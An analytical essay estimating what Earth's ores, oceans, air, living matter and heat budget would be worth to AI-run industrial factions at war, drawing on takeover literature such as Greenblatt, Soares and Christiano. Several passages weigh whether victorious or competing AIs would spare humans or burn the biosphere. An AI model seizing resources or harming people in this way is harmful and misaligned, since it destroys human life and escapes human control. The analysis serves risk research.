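# What Earth's land, oceans, air and industry would be worth to machine factions at war

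## The question and the quantities it turns on

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) systems to become able to run mines, power plants and factories without human workers, and to control the robots that do the manual labour. Such an industry could build more of itself as long as it had energy and raw materials. If two or more groups with such industries went to war, each would have to choose where to expand. Earth has ores, oceans, sunlight and nearly every factory in existence. The rest of the solar system has far more energy and matter, but a combatant would have to launch machines from Earth to reach them. How much Earth would add to a combatant's strength depends on physics, engineering and strategy, and two common claims about it support opposite answers.

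Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that machines with no reason to spare Earth would find even its tiny share of sunlight worth taking. He reports that effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, commonly hold the opposite view. They claim that Earth has such a small share of the solar system's energy and matter that machines would go to the asteroids or the Sun and leave it alone.

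The rival claim is that machines would use Earth first because it is nearest. In a 2024 podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the independent researcher described an automated economy that spreads locally at first, then to trading partners, then to the oceans and into space. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) adds that an AI able to reach the asteroids could harvest both them and Earth, and that the energy in Earth's living matter would be worth having whenever it exceeded the energy spent on getting it.

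Both claims may be true, because a resource's size determines how much a combatant can eventually gain from it, and its distance determines how soon. The order in which resources are collected hardly matters in peacetime, since the asteroids will still be available later, but it may matter a great deal in a war, because a side that loses in the first year can collect nothing afterwards.

### Factions, conversion and three kinds of value

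A *machine faction* is a combatant for which AI systems and robots make most of the decisions and do most of the work, whether or not humans rule it. A state with a human president counts if machines run its planning, factories and armed forces, but an army that flies drones and depends on human factory workers does not. The distinction matters because human labour limits growth. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that extra factories are worth less today if there are no extra people to staff them, whereas a machine economy can add workers along with the factories. Such an economy can keep growing until natural resources run short. After that, he argues, industrial and military power depends more on access to those resources than on population or skill.

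*Conversion* means turning land, sea, air or living matter to industrial or military use on a scale that ends its present use. If a faction covers a desert with solar panels, that is conversion, because plants, animals and herders lose the ground and the faction gains electricity. Capturing a port is occupation, since ships go on loading there under a new owner. Bombing a city is destruction, because the old use ends without a new one replacing it, and whatever the attacker gains comes from the enemy's loss. When heat from inland factories warms a sea, that is pollution, a by-product that nobody uses.

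Pollution and conversion overlap. A faction that cools its power plants with seawater is using the sea, so once the warmed water has killed off the fishery, this is conversion as well as pollution. The two may be equally deadly to the people and animals living there, but they differ in what the faction gets.

We also need to distinguish three kinds of value. Suppose a baker has two ovens and can buy a third. The *total value* of ovens to him is the value of his whole bakery, because without any he sells no bread. The *marginal value* of the third oven is the extra bread he could bake and sell with it, which may be almost none if two ovens already bake enough for his street. The third oven also has *denial value* if buying it would stop a rival across the road from opening next week, which could make it worth buying even if he never used it.

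The marginal value of Earth to a machine faction is what the faction gains by adding Earth to what it already has. This value changes as the faction grows. A faction with nothing in space draws all its strength from Earth, so another mine or coastline may be the most valuable thing it can get. Earth would add very little to one that already collects a good part of the Sun's light. People who disagree about whether machines would "need" Earth are often picturing factions at these different stages. Denial value depends instead on what the enemy holds. Even if Earth adds nothing to one side, it may still be worth taking if the other side's only chip plants are there.

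### Energy on Earth and beyond it

Energy is the most convenient common measure of what a place offers, because mining, refining, manufacturing, computing and launching rockets all use it. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts (W). A kettle uses about 2,000 watts and a human brain about 20. Larger quantities are written as powers of ten, such as 10¹³, which is a one followed by thirteen zeros.

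| Quantity | Power | Multiple of human energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, from all sources | about 2 × 10¹³ W | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth, at the top of the atmosphere | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | about 8,500 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | about 19 trillion |

The Sun shines in every direction, and Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of its light. To collect most of the rest, a faction would need a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun that together capture much of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson discussed structures of this kind in 1960, but nobody has begun to build one.

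In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman turned these ratios into numbers of workers. He supposed that solar panels, or another source of similar scale, supplied power equal to 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight arriving at Earth. Shared among everyone now alive, that is about a million watts per person, compared with a few thousand today. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If computers and robots were as efficient as biology, a million watts would therefore run 50,000 brains' worth of AI or 10,000 human-sized robots for each living person. Shulman mentions the two together, but either would use the full million watts. Much of this energy currently belongs to no one, because most of the sunlight that reaches Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and the territory of states covers only a minority of the planet's surface.

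Shulman estimates that the solar energy and the capacity to shed heat beyond Earth are about 2 billion times Earth's. He does not assume that machines would use all of it, since they would stop building when another collector was no longer worth adding. The top of the range he considers is a billion times Earth's budget, which would raise the 50,000 brains per person to 50 trillion.

These workforce estimates assume more efficient hardware than exists today. Nvidia rates its H100 chip, which Shulman thinks is close to a human brain in raw computing speed, at up to 700 watts, or thirty-five times what a brain consumes. This matters little when comparing places, because a chip that uses more power shrinks the workforce both on Earth and in space. Heat does affect the comparison, because all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat and Earth has a limited surface from which to radiate it.

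The factor of 2 billion is the strongest number in favor of the view that machine factions wouldn't need Earth, and it also matters for war. *How to make the future better*, an essay on preparing for advanced AI, warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology might seize unowned resources in the solar system. With a billion times the energy that Earth gets from sunlight, it could outgrow its rivals and dominate them without fighting. But only an industry that had finished growing, or nearly so, would have that much energy. A faction would start with none of it, and how much it could use during a war depends on how quickly its industry grew.

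### Doubling time

The *doubling time* of an automated industry is the time it takes to double its productive capacity. Ten doublings multiply that capacity by 1,024, and twelve multiply it by 4,096. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that if a state's robots doubled twelve times in a year, rivals a year behind might find the asteroids and the Moon already full of machines loyal to the first mover, whose lead in resources could last even after rivals caught up in technology.

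The doubling time is far less certain than the arithmetic. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year if AI did all the mental work. Suppose a faction's industry started out using as much power as humanity does now and doubled every year. After 13 years it would use 8,192 times as much, which is about the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Another 31 years would multiply that by about 2.1 billion, to roughly the whole output of the Sun. Shulman thinks that energy supply could eventually double every month. At that pace the two stages would take 13 months and 31 months.

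The calculation leaves out nearly everything that would slow a real industry, including heat, poor ores, long voyages between planets and enemy fire. It also assumes that the faction fills Earth before leaving, which no faction would have to do. It still helps put the factor of 2 billion in proportion, because an industry that can keep doubling would close that gap in only 31 doublings. Those doublings would not help a faction that lost the war during the thirteen before them.

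### Evidence on the wartime case

No machine faction exists. No factory today can build a copy of itself from raw materials, and no state or army runs mainly on AI and robots. The figures for sunlight, heat and gravity come from well-established physics, but those for machines that nobody has built are engineering estimates that vary widely in quality. Davidson and Hadshar describe their work as a rough research note and say that self-reinforcing industrial growth has had "remarkably little attention".

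Much less has been written about war between machine factions. Most authors who discuss what AI systems would do with Earth imagine that the systems have already won and have no equal rival. Anyone making a wartime estimate has to rely partly on work about peacetime growth, which assumes that factories are not under attack.

Ryan Greenblatt's short essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, illustrates the peacetime reasoning and its limits. Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans alive would delay the victors' industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The delay would reduce the resources they end up with by well under a billionth, so even a faint wish to spare people might be enough. He makes an exception for several AIs that compete in a massive industrial race and cannot coordinate. If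 any one of them would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by sparing humans, a faint wish would not be enough. He gives no separate probability for this exception, and he calls the whole topic very speculative.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano comes closest to stating the wartime case directly, in a comment beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argued that growing a couple of days faster gains a society as a whole almost nothing in the long run, but can bring one actor in a conflict a much larger share of the total. He thought war between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares replied that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano believed. Both said they had not thought about these matters much.

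Doubling time gives a rough check on Christiano's point. If one of two equal factions gets two days ahead, it will be about 0.4 per cent larger than its rival if their industry doubles every year, and about 5 per cent larger if it doubles every month. Neither margin looks decisive. A two-day lead would decide a war only if industry doubled within days, or if the leading faction used the time to seize something its enemy could not replace.

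## Land, oceans, air and living matter as raw material

Whether a faction could replace what it took from Earth depends partly on whether it took a stock or a flow. A *stock*, such as the coal in a seam, runs down with use. A *flow*, such as sunlight, keeps arriving even after a faction collects some of it. Metal is a stock, but unlike coal it can be reused, because a foundry can melt down old machines.

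Fuel stocks matter less as industry grows. Fuel that would last humanity 85 years at today's rate of use would last less than four days if industry used as much power as Earth receives from sunlight.

### Ores on land

Land's main advantage over the Moon and the asteroids is that natural processes have already done part of the refining. Hot water moving through cracks in the crust dissolved copper from large volumes of rock and deposited it where conditions changed. Rivers carried off light sand and left gravel rich in tin ore.

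Even these deposits contain little metal. A copper mine processes roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (Binder, 2026), a study of how little energy an automated economy would need to build its power supply. Grinding the rock takes far more energy than the chemistry that frees the copper. Copper is about a hundredth as concentrated in ordinary crust as in this ore, so a faction without a deposit would have to grind roughly 20,000 tonnes of rock per tonne of metal.

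The Moon's crust contains much the same elements as Earth's, but it had no rivers and little hot water to concentrate the rare ones. Lunar rock is still a good source of oxygen, silicon, aluminium and iron, which are main ingredients of ordinary rock. Nobody has found copper or tin ore there. Metallic asteroids consist mostly of iron and nickel, and many asteroids are richer than Earth's crust in platinum and similar metals. A faction that lost its mines on Earth could therefore find new iron and nickel in space more easily than new copper or tin.

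Binder's solar design shows how much metal a large build-out would take. It uses a thin plastic film with light-absorbing layers inside, plus cables and batteries, and every part needs to last only one year. A square metre of film at a sunny site delivers about 40 watts, averaged over day and night. The table gives the metal and other elements required for build-outs of three sizes. A terawatt (TW) is 10¹² watts, and a petawatt (PW) is 1,000 TW. Humanity now uses about 18 TW, and generating 6 PW would mean covering all the land on Earth with this film.

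| Element | Needed for 18 TW (million tonnes) | Needed for 1 PW | Needed for 6 PW | Known reserves | Size at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | 0.06 PW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 0.07 PW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 0.5 PW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 0.5 PW |
| Copper | 15.9 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1.1 PW |
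| Lead | 1.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | 1.6 PW |
| Iron | 495 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3.2 PW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | beyond 6 PW |

The last column is the reserves divided by the amount needed per watt. It puts some shortages earlier than Binder's text does. He writes that copper would become a constraint only after panels covered most of the land, but on his figures copper reserves would run out at less than a fifth of the land. Including known deposits that are too poor or too costly to mine today raises the total to 1,500 million tonnes, enough for a little over a quarter of the land. Nickel, which the text does not discuss, would run out at about half the build-out that exhausts copper.

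Reserves are the deposits that companies can mine profitably with present methods, so a faction that used them up would turn to poorer rock and spend more energy. It could also change the design. Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. Nearly all the nickel goes into battery electrodes, so a faction willing to do without power at night would need very little of it. Aluminium, which makes up about 8 per cent of the crust, is a good substitute for copper. An aluminium cable weighs about half as much as a copper one with the same length and resistance, but aluminium takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to produce, so the two cables take roughly the same energy to make.

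In a short war, a faction would be much more likely to run short of mining capacity than of ore. A 1 PW system would need nearly forty times as much copper as the world's mines now produce in a year. If the system were rebuilt every year and a tenth of its copper were lost each time, replacing that copper would take about four times today's annual mine output.

### Seawater, deuterium and open ocean

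The oceans hold 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Industry needs water for cooling and chemical processing, and can split it to make hydrogen. A faction on Earth could get water with a pipe and a pump, but in space it would have to dig up and heat ice from craters near the Moon's poles or water-bearing minerals from asteroids.

Seawater is a poor ore for most elements. The world's iodine resources are at least 90 billion tonnes, almost all of it in the sea. Binder's 1 PW system needs only a thousandth of that, but the faction would have to process a thousandth of the ocean to get it, more than a million cubic kilometres of water. Magnesium is a better prospect because each tonne of seawater contains a little over a kilogram of it, and companies have extracted it commercially. Lumps of manganese ore on parts of the deep sea floor also contain nickel and copper, which could relieve two of the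 shortages in the table.

The largest store of energy in the ocean is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel nuclear fusion. It is the only stock on Earth that even a very large industry could not use up quickly. About one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms in seawater is deuterium, nearly 5 × 10¹⁶ kilograms in all. Fusing all of it as completely as physics allows would release about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in 3 million years.

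The value of the ocean's deuterium in a war depends on whether anyone can build fusion reactors. No fusion power plant exists, and Binder left fusion out of his design because it remains speculative and would probably require large plants that take a long time to build. Comets and the giant planets also contain deuterium, but the ocean would be much easier to reach. Waste heat would limit how fast a faction could burn the fuel on Earth.

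The sea surface could also supply a flow of energy. The oceans cover about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and if floating panels worked as well as Binder's panels on land, they could deliver about 14 PW, more than twice the figure for all the land. They would probably do much worse. Steel staples hold the film in his design to the ground, but a floating version would need buoyant supports and moorings, and would have to survive salt and storms. The energy needed to build the system also rises with distance. Binder estimates that a system with batteries takes 0.9 megajoules (million joules) to build for each watt it delivers 1,000 kilometres away, and 2.45 megajoules if the cable is 3,000 kilometres long. Putting the factories on floating platforms beside the panels would avoid the cable, but the factories would then have to withstand the sea too.

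Because of these drawbacks, a faction would probably cover deserts before much open ocean. The sea would become attractive once good land ran short or enemies held it. Besides being a place to collect energy and materials, the ocean can absorb a great deal of heat.

### Air as feedstock and as a nuisance

Air supplies oxygen wherever a machine is. A diesel engine takes in what it needs, but a rocket must carry oxygen along with its fuel, and burning one kilogram of methane uses four kilograms of oxygen. Binder's batteries store energy by turning rust back into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again, using oxygen from the air. On the Moon, these batteries would need their own oxygen supply. Lunar rock contains plenty, but extracting it takes energy. Burning every living thing on Earth would use little more than a thousandth of the oxygen in the air, so there is no danger of running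 short here.

Nitrogen makes up 78 per cent of the atmosphere. Chemical plants turn it into ammonia, the starting point for fertiliser and most military explosives. Lunar rock has almost none, so nitrogen is one of the few bulk materials a faction on the Moon would have to import.

The air also contains carbon, which is scarce on the Moon too. *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2* puts the carbon in atmospheric carbon dioxide at about 750 billion tonnes. Binder's film is mostly plastic, but covering all the land with it and building the rest of the system would take only 22 billion tonnes of carbon. Atmospheric carbon dioxide is so dilute that collecting it means moving huge volumes of air. A faction in a hurry would start with coal, oil and gas, whose reserves hold about a trillion tonnes of carbon in concentrated form.

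But air also damages equipment and blocks light. Moisture ruins the light-absorbing layers in Binder's panels, so each panel needs a barrier of aluminium oxide on both faces. That barrier accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the energy needed to make the panel. Dust settles on the surface, and wind will carry off a thin film unless something holds it down. Night, clouds and the atmosphere cut the average sunlight at a good site to about 200 watts per square metre, compared with about 1,360 for a panel in space that always faces the Sun.

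Space has hazards, including radiation that damages electronics, and the atmosphere blocks most of that radiation. But a solar collector gets so much more sunlight in space that air is a poor reason to put one on Earth. Air is a better reason to keep chemical plants here, because they can draw in oxygen and nitrogen that they would otherwise have to extract or import.

### Living matter as fuel

Living matter contains both carbon and chemical energy, and no other world is known to have it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. He added that the figure was from memory and that he had not done the calculation for years.

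His figure is about right. The usual estimate of living matter comes from a 2018 census by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues, which found 550 billion tonnes of carbon in all living things. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of it, as *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* reports. To turn carbon into dry plant matter, *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes* multiplies by two. Dry wood releases about 19 megajoules per kilogram when it burns. Treating all life as dry wood, the calculation runs as follows:

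- 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg of carbon × 2 = 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of dry matter
- 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg × 19 million J/kg = 2.1 × 10²² J
- 2.1 × 10²² J ÷ 1.5 × 10¹⁴ m² of land = 140 million J/m²

A sunny site receives about 17 million joules per square metre in a day, so the average square metre of land holds about as much energy as eight days of sunlight. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, found a ratio of ten, using rounder numbers and eight hours of sunshine a day.

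Many places differ greatly from the average. Wood makes up about 70 per cent of plant matter, according to *The Woody Planet*, and forests hold close to 80 per cent of all living matter on Earth. Deserts, which suit solar panels best, have almost no living matter to burn.

Soares's ratio makes living matter look more valuable than it is, because a faction can burn a forest only once. If a power plant turned a third of the heat into electricity, burning the living matter on an average square metre of land would yield about 47 million joules. One of Binder's panels on the same ground would produce that much in two weeks and continue for the rest of the year. Plants also collect energy far less efficiently. On Freitas's figures for plant growth and its energy content, the average square metre of land stores about half a watt in new growth, compared with 40 watts from the panel.

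| Store of energy on Earth | Energy | How long it would last at today's human energy use | Equivalent in sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living matter | 2 × 10²² J | 33 years | 1.4 days |
| Reserves of coal, oil and gas | about 4 × 10²² J | about 65 years | about 3 days |
| Deuterium in the oceans | 1.6 × 10³¹ J | 25 billion years | 3 million years |

Freitas's total for the biosphere is higher, at about 10²³ joules, because he assumed twice as much carbon and counted moist tissue as if it were dry wood. Even his figure equals just under a week of sunlight.

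A faction would gain almost nothing from using human bodies as fuel. Humanity contains about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would release roughly the energy that reaches Earth from the Sun in 15 seconds. The well-known argument that an AI could use people's atoms for something else is correct in principle, but those atoms are a tiny share of the material available.

Christiano made a similar point in his reply to Soares. He accepted that burning the biosphere could speed up development slightly, but called the gain a rounding error compared with the time a faction might save by building at full speed without keeping Earth habitable. The figures support this for a large industry. The gain might matter more to a faction no bigger than today's economy, for which 33 years of human energy use is a substantial reserve. But that faction would have to cut and haul trees from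 across the continents, while coal and gas are concentrated in mines and wells that already operate, so burning forests would make sense mainly for a faction that had lost access to those.

Machines are therefore much more likely to displace living things for the land and light they occupy than for what they are made of. Clearing a forest for solar panels destroys it just as burning it for fuel would, but the motive affects which places are at risk first. A faction looking for light would start with sunny, open land and leave dense forest until later, while one looking for fuel would start with the dense forest.

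### Machines that feed on living matter

Microscopic machines might have more use for living tissue than conventional industry would. In the 1980s the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that self-copying machines the size of bacteria could spread on the wind and destroy the biosphere within days, a scenario known as "grey goo". Nobody has built such a machine, and some researchers doubt that anyone can. Freitas set out to calculate how fast such machines could destroy the biosphere.

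Living matter suits these machines because it supplies both building material and fuel. It is about 23 per cent carbon by weight, compared with 0.03 per cent for crustal rock, and most rock offers very little usable energy. Freitas assumed a machine of about 70 million atoms that copied itself every 100 seconds. At that rate, one machine's descendants could consume the biosphere in a little over two hours if nothing slowed them down.

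He argued that heat would slow them down, because every copy releases energy as it forms. He estimated the minimum length of the final doubling as:

t = E ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

Here t is the time in seconds, E is the energy the machines release in joules, and T is Earth's mean surface temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The expression in brackets is the heat Earth radiates at that temperature minus the sunlight it absorbs, which is the most heat the machines can add without making the planet hotter.

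Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machines would release 100 megajoules. If the machines let Earth's mean temperature rise to 300 kelvin (27 °C), heat would start to limit their growth when they had consumed only 0.001 per cent of the biosphere. The 17 doublings needed to consume the rest would take about seven months. Keeping the warming to about 4 degrees would extend this to 20 months. He concluded that careful monitoring would reveal the machines early enough for defenders to stop them.

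The computer scientist Hal Finney disputed that conclusion within weeks in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He praised the calculations but called the 20-month case absurd because it assumes that the machines try to escape notice while they consume the world. He also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was too pessimistic about their efficiency, since plants use about 38. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Finney also objected that Freitas treated detecting the machines as nearly the same as defeating them. One of the proposed defences would send 10²¹ tiny robots to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, which requires far better technology than the attackers have.

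Finney's objections to the defence are convincing, and they matter for war because an enemy faction would have no reason to stay hidden once its attack had begun. But the 100-megajoule figure raises a problem that neither he nor Freitas pursued very far. Dry wood contains only 19 megajoules per kilogram, so machines that needed 100 megajoules to make each kilogram of themselves would have to burn more than five kilograms of wood to do it. They would burn most of the biosphere as fuel and turn relatively little of it into machines. Freitas acknowledged that chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert everything. More efficient machines would avoid the shortage, and they would also be the fast ones that Finney worried about.

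In other versions of the scenario, the machines don't feed on living matter. Freitas considered airborne machines that build themselves from gases in the air and run on sunlight. Their growth would stop accelerating once they had used about 0.2 per cent of the carbon in the atmosphere, because they would then be shading one another. He also considered machines that live on bare rock, which would destroy life on land by covering it. If they covered all the land, they could collect about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts (6 PW), the same figure Binder obtained a quarter of a century later for ordinary panels. They would need at least 2.6 years to build up a mass equal to that of all living things.

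## Waste heat as a limit on industry and computing on Earth

Heat would limit how fast the microscopic machines that Freitas imagined could work, and it would limit ordinary industry in much the same way. A river or the wind can carry *waste heat* away from a factory, but only to somewhere else on Earth. The planet can lose it only by radiating it to space.

A *heat ceiling* is the most power anyone can use on Earth before its temperature passes a stated limit. A faction that wants living things to survive has a lower ceiling than one that cares only about its machines.

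### The planet's energy balance

Sunlight reaches Earth at 1,361 watts per square metre. Earth's surface area is four times that of the disc of sunlight it intercepts, so the average over the whole planet is 340 W/m². Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30 per cent of this. Earth absorbs the other 238 W/m², or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W in all, and must radiate the same amount to keep a steady temperature.

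The heat that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature:

F = σT⁴

Here F is the radiated power in watts per square metre, T is the temperature in kelvin, and σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Doubling the temperature multiplies the radiated power by sixteen. A body that radiates 238 W/m² has a temperature of 255 K (−18 °C), which is roughly Earth's temperature as seen from space. The ground averages 288 K (15 °C) because water vapour, carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases absorb much of the heat it gives off and send some of it back.

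Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add industry to this balance. They are astrophysicists who wanted to know how long a civilisation with growing energy use could keep its planet habitable. Assuming that a fixed share of the ground's radiation escapes, they get the following formula for the warming, ΔT:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the present surface temperature and Q is the extra heat in watts per square metre. For an industry that releases 10¹⁵ W, the steps are:

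- 10¹⁵ W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² of planet = 2.0 W/m²
- 2.0 ÷ 238 = 0.0082
- 288 K × (1.0082^(1/4) − 1) = 0.6 K

The result is too low because the greenhouse effect would not stay fixed. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Climate scientists' central estimate is that each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the surface by about 0.8 K, compared with 0.3 K in the formula. The table uses both figures.

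| Heat released on Earth | Per square metre | Eventual warming without feedbacks | Eventual warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 × 10¹³ W (humanity today) | 0.04 W | 0.01 K | 0.03 K |
| 10¹⁵ W | 2.0 W | 0.6 K | 1.6 K |
| 4 × 10¹⁵ W | 7.8 W | 2.3 K | 6 K |
| 10¹⁶ W | 20 W | 5.8 K | 16 K or more |

The last row is the least certain, because the 0.8 K estimate comes from studies of smaller changes and the feedbacks probably strengthen as the planet warms. Balbi and Lingam tested their formula against climate simulations of the waste heat that the United States and western Europe might release in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. They call this good agreement, but the test is odd because winds carry heat out of a warm region, and a formula for the global average leaves that out.

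Balbi and Lingam use 6 K as the limit on how much warming life could stand, a figure from simulations in which the loss of some species leads to the loss of others that depend on them. They also mention an older threshold of 12 K, at which heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. With climate feedbacks included, the 6 K limit caps waste heat at about 4 × 10¹⁵ W, roughly 200 times humanity's present energy use. This limit is generous, since much smaller changes already harm crops and coral reefs.

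### Sunlight, reactors and imported power

The source of a faction's energy affects how much of it counts towards the ceiling. Nuclear reactors release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A typical fission plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each watt of electricity adds about three watts of heat to the planet. Fusion plants with steam turbines would probably do about the same. Power beamed down from satellites also adds all its energy to Earth, but the satellite can release most of its own waste heat into space.

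Sunlight that Earth already absorbs turns into heat whether or not it powers a computer first. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, an essay on heat as a limit to AI growth, Zhu and Zhu (2026) therefore call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe. This is true of wind but only partly true of solar, because dark panels absorb light that bright ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam include this effect in their model but treat the panels as perfectly efficient. The next table assumes instead that panels reflect 5 per cent of the light and turn 20 per cent into electricity.

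| Source | Heat added to Earth for each watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fission, or fusion with a steam turbine | about 3 W |
| Power beamed from space | a little over 1 W |
| Panels on desert that reflects 35 per cent of sunlight | up to 1.5 W |
| Panels on darker land that reflects 15 per cent | up to 0.5 W |
| Panels on open sea that reflects 6 per cent | about 0.05 W |
| Wind | about 0 |

The figures for panels are upper limits because the air and clouds would have absorbed some of the reflected light anyway. They reverse part of the earlier case for covering deserts before oceans. Deserts are cheaper to build on, but electricity from desert panels could warm the planet more than beamed power would, while panels on the sea would add almost no heat. A faction approaching the heat limit would have a reason to move its collectors offshore.

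The distinction also affects Shulman's estimate of how many machine workers Earth could power. He assumed they could use 5 or 10 per cent of sunlight, which he told 80,000 Hours would be close to the most the planet could sustain. That is between 9 × 10¹⁵ and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ W. Very efficient solar panels on dark surfaces might supply this much without killing off most life. Generating even the lower amount by fusion would warm the planet by about 14 K.

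### Where a runaway greenhouse would begin

A planet with oceans can radiate only so much heat, although the fourth-power law seems to let any planet shed more by getting hotter. As the sea warms, more water evaporates, until the lower air holds so much vapour that no heat from the ground can radiate directly to space. Only the upper part of the vapour then radiates to space, and it stays at about the same temperature however hot the ground becomes. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) puts the most that such an atmosphere can radiate at around 300 W/m², compared with the roughly 240 W/m² that Earth absorbs now. If incoming heat stays above that maximum, the surface keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated.

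Research on other planets supports adding waste heat to this budget. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) studies planets that their stars' gravity squeezes and heats from within, and treats a watt of internal heat as equivalent to a watt of absorbed starlight. It gives published values for the limit of 280 to 310 W/m², including a widely used one of 282. Subtracting the sunlight that Earth absorbs gives the power needed to start a runaway:

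- (282 − 240) W/m² × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² = 2.1 × 10¹⁶ W
- (300 − 240) W/m² × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² = 3.1 × 10¹⁶ W

The highest published value would raise this threshold to 3.6 × 10¹⁶ W. A range of 2 to 3 × 10¹⁶ W is therefore reasonable, or a little over a thousand times humanity's energy use. This range comes from models that treat the atmosphere as a single column of moist air. Dry regions such as the subtropics let more heat out, which would raise the threshold. But extra water vapour would lower it by absorbing some of the sunlight that Earth now reflects.

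### Published limits and countdowns

Balbi and Lingam count from 1800, when humanity used about 6,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year. If energy use had grown by 1 per cent a year from then on, their formula gives 6 K of warming after about 970 years. At 2 per cent it would take half as long. They conclude that a civilisation confined to its planet will make it uninhabitable in roughly a thousand years unless it stops growing or moves its industry into space.

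Their second threshold, the *moist greenhouse*, is less reliable. In this state, at about 330 K, a planet gradually loses its water to space. By their formula, warming Earth the 42 K needed to reach it takes 172 W/m² of waste heat. The planet would then be radiating 410 W/m², far more than a wet atmosphere can let out, so a runaway greenhouse would already have begun at about a third of the 172 W/m² or less.

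Their estimate of how far a civilisation could grow also seems to contain a mistake. They find an upper limit of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use. Humanity scores about 0.73, and each tenfold increase in energy use adds 0.1. Their limit corresponds to between 0.3 × 10¹⁵ and 1 × 10¹⁵ W, which by their own formula would warm Earth by only 0.2 to 0.6 K. Their equation produces these scores if the heat flux is entered as a multiple of Earth's sunlight, when it should be in watts per square metre. With the right units, the score is nearly 1.2. The warming formula does not depend on this step.

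Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when Earth would get as hot as boiling water (373 K), which they call the "Kelvin limit". They write the time to reach it as t = k/r, where r is the yearly growth rate of energy demand and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which demand must grow to reach the limit. They find that k is 10, so at 15 per cent growth Earth would reach the limit in 67 years.

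Three of their assumptions need changing:

- The value of 10 fits a planet that starts at 255 K, which leaves out the greenhouse effect. Starting from 288 K halves the power required, from 4.3 to 2.2 × 10¹⁷ W.
- A runaway would begin at about a tenth of even the lower figure.
- The growth rate of 15 per cent describes AI's electricity use, which was 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all human energy use from the first year. If only AI grew that fast, it would take a little over a century to reach their limit.

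The first two changes bring the limit closer and the third pushes it further away. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, adds that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it reached 373 K. These corrections affect how much industry Earth can hold more than when growth must stop. At 15 per cent growth, a twentyfold error in the limit moves the date by only 20 years, but it changes the number of factories and computers Earth can hold by the same factor of twenty.

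The claim that economic growth would "boil the oceans" has a similar basis. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, takes the argument from the physicist Tom Murphy and calculates that 2.2 × 10¹⁷ W of waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C. He estimates that this would take about 414 years at historical growth rates, or 26 years if a superintelligent AI made the economy grow by 35 per cent a year. He assumes that energy use would grow nine-tenths as fast as the economy, or 31.5 per cent a year, but uses 35 per cent to calculate the time. With his assumed rate, the correct figure is 30 years.

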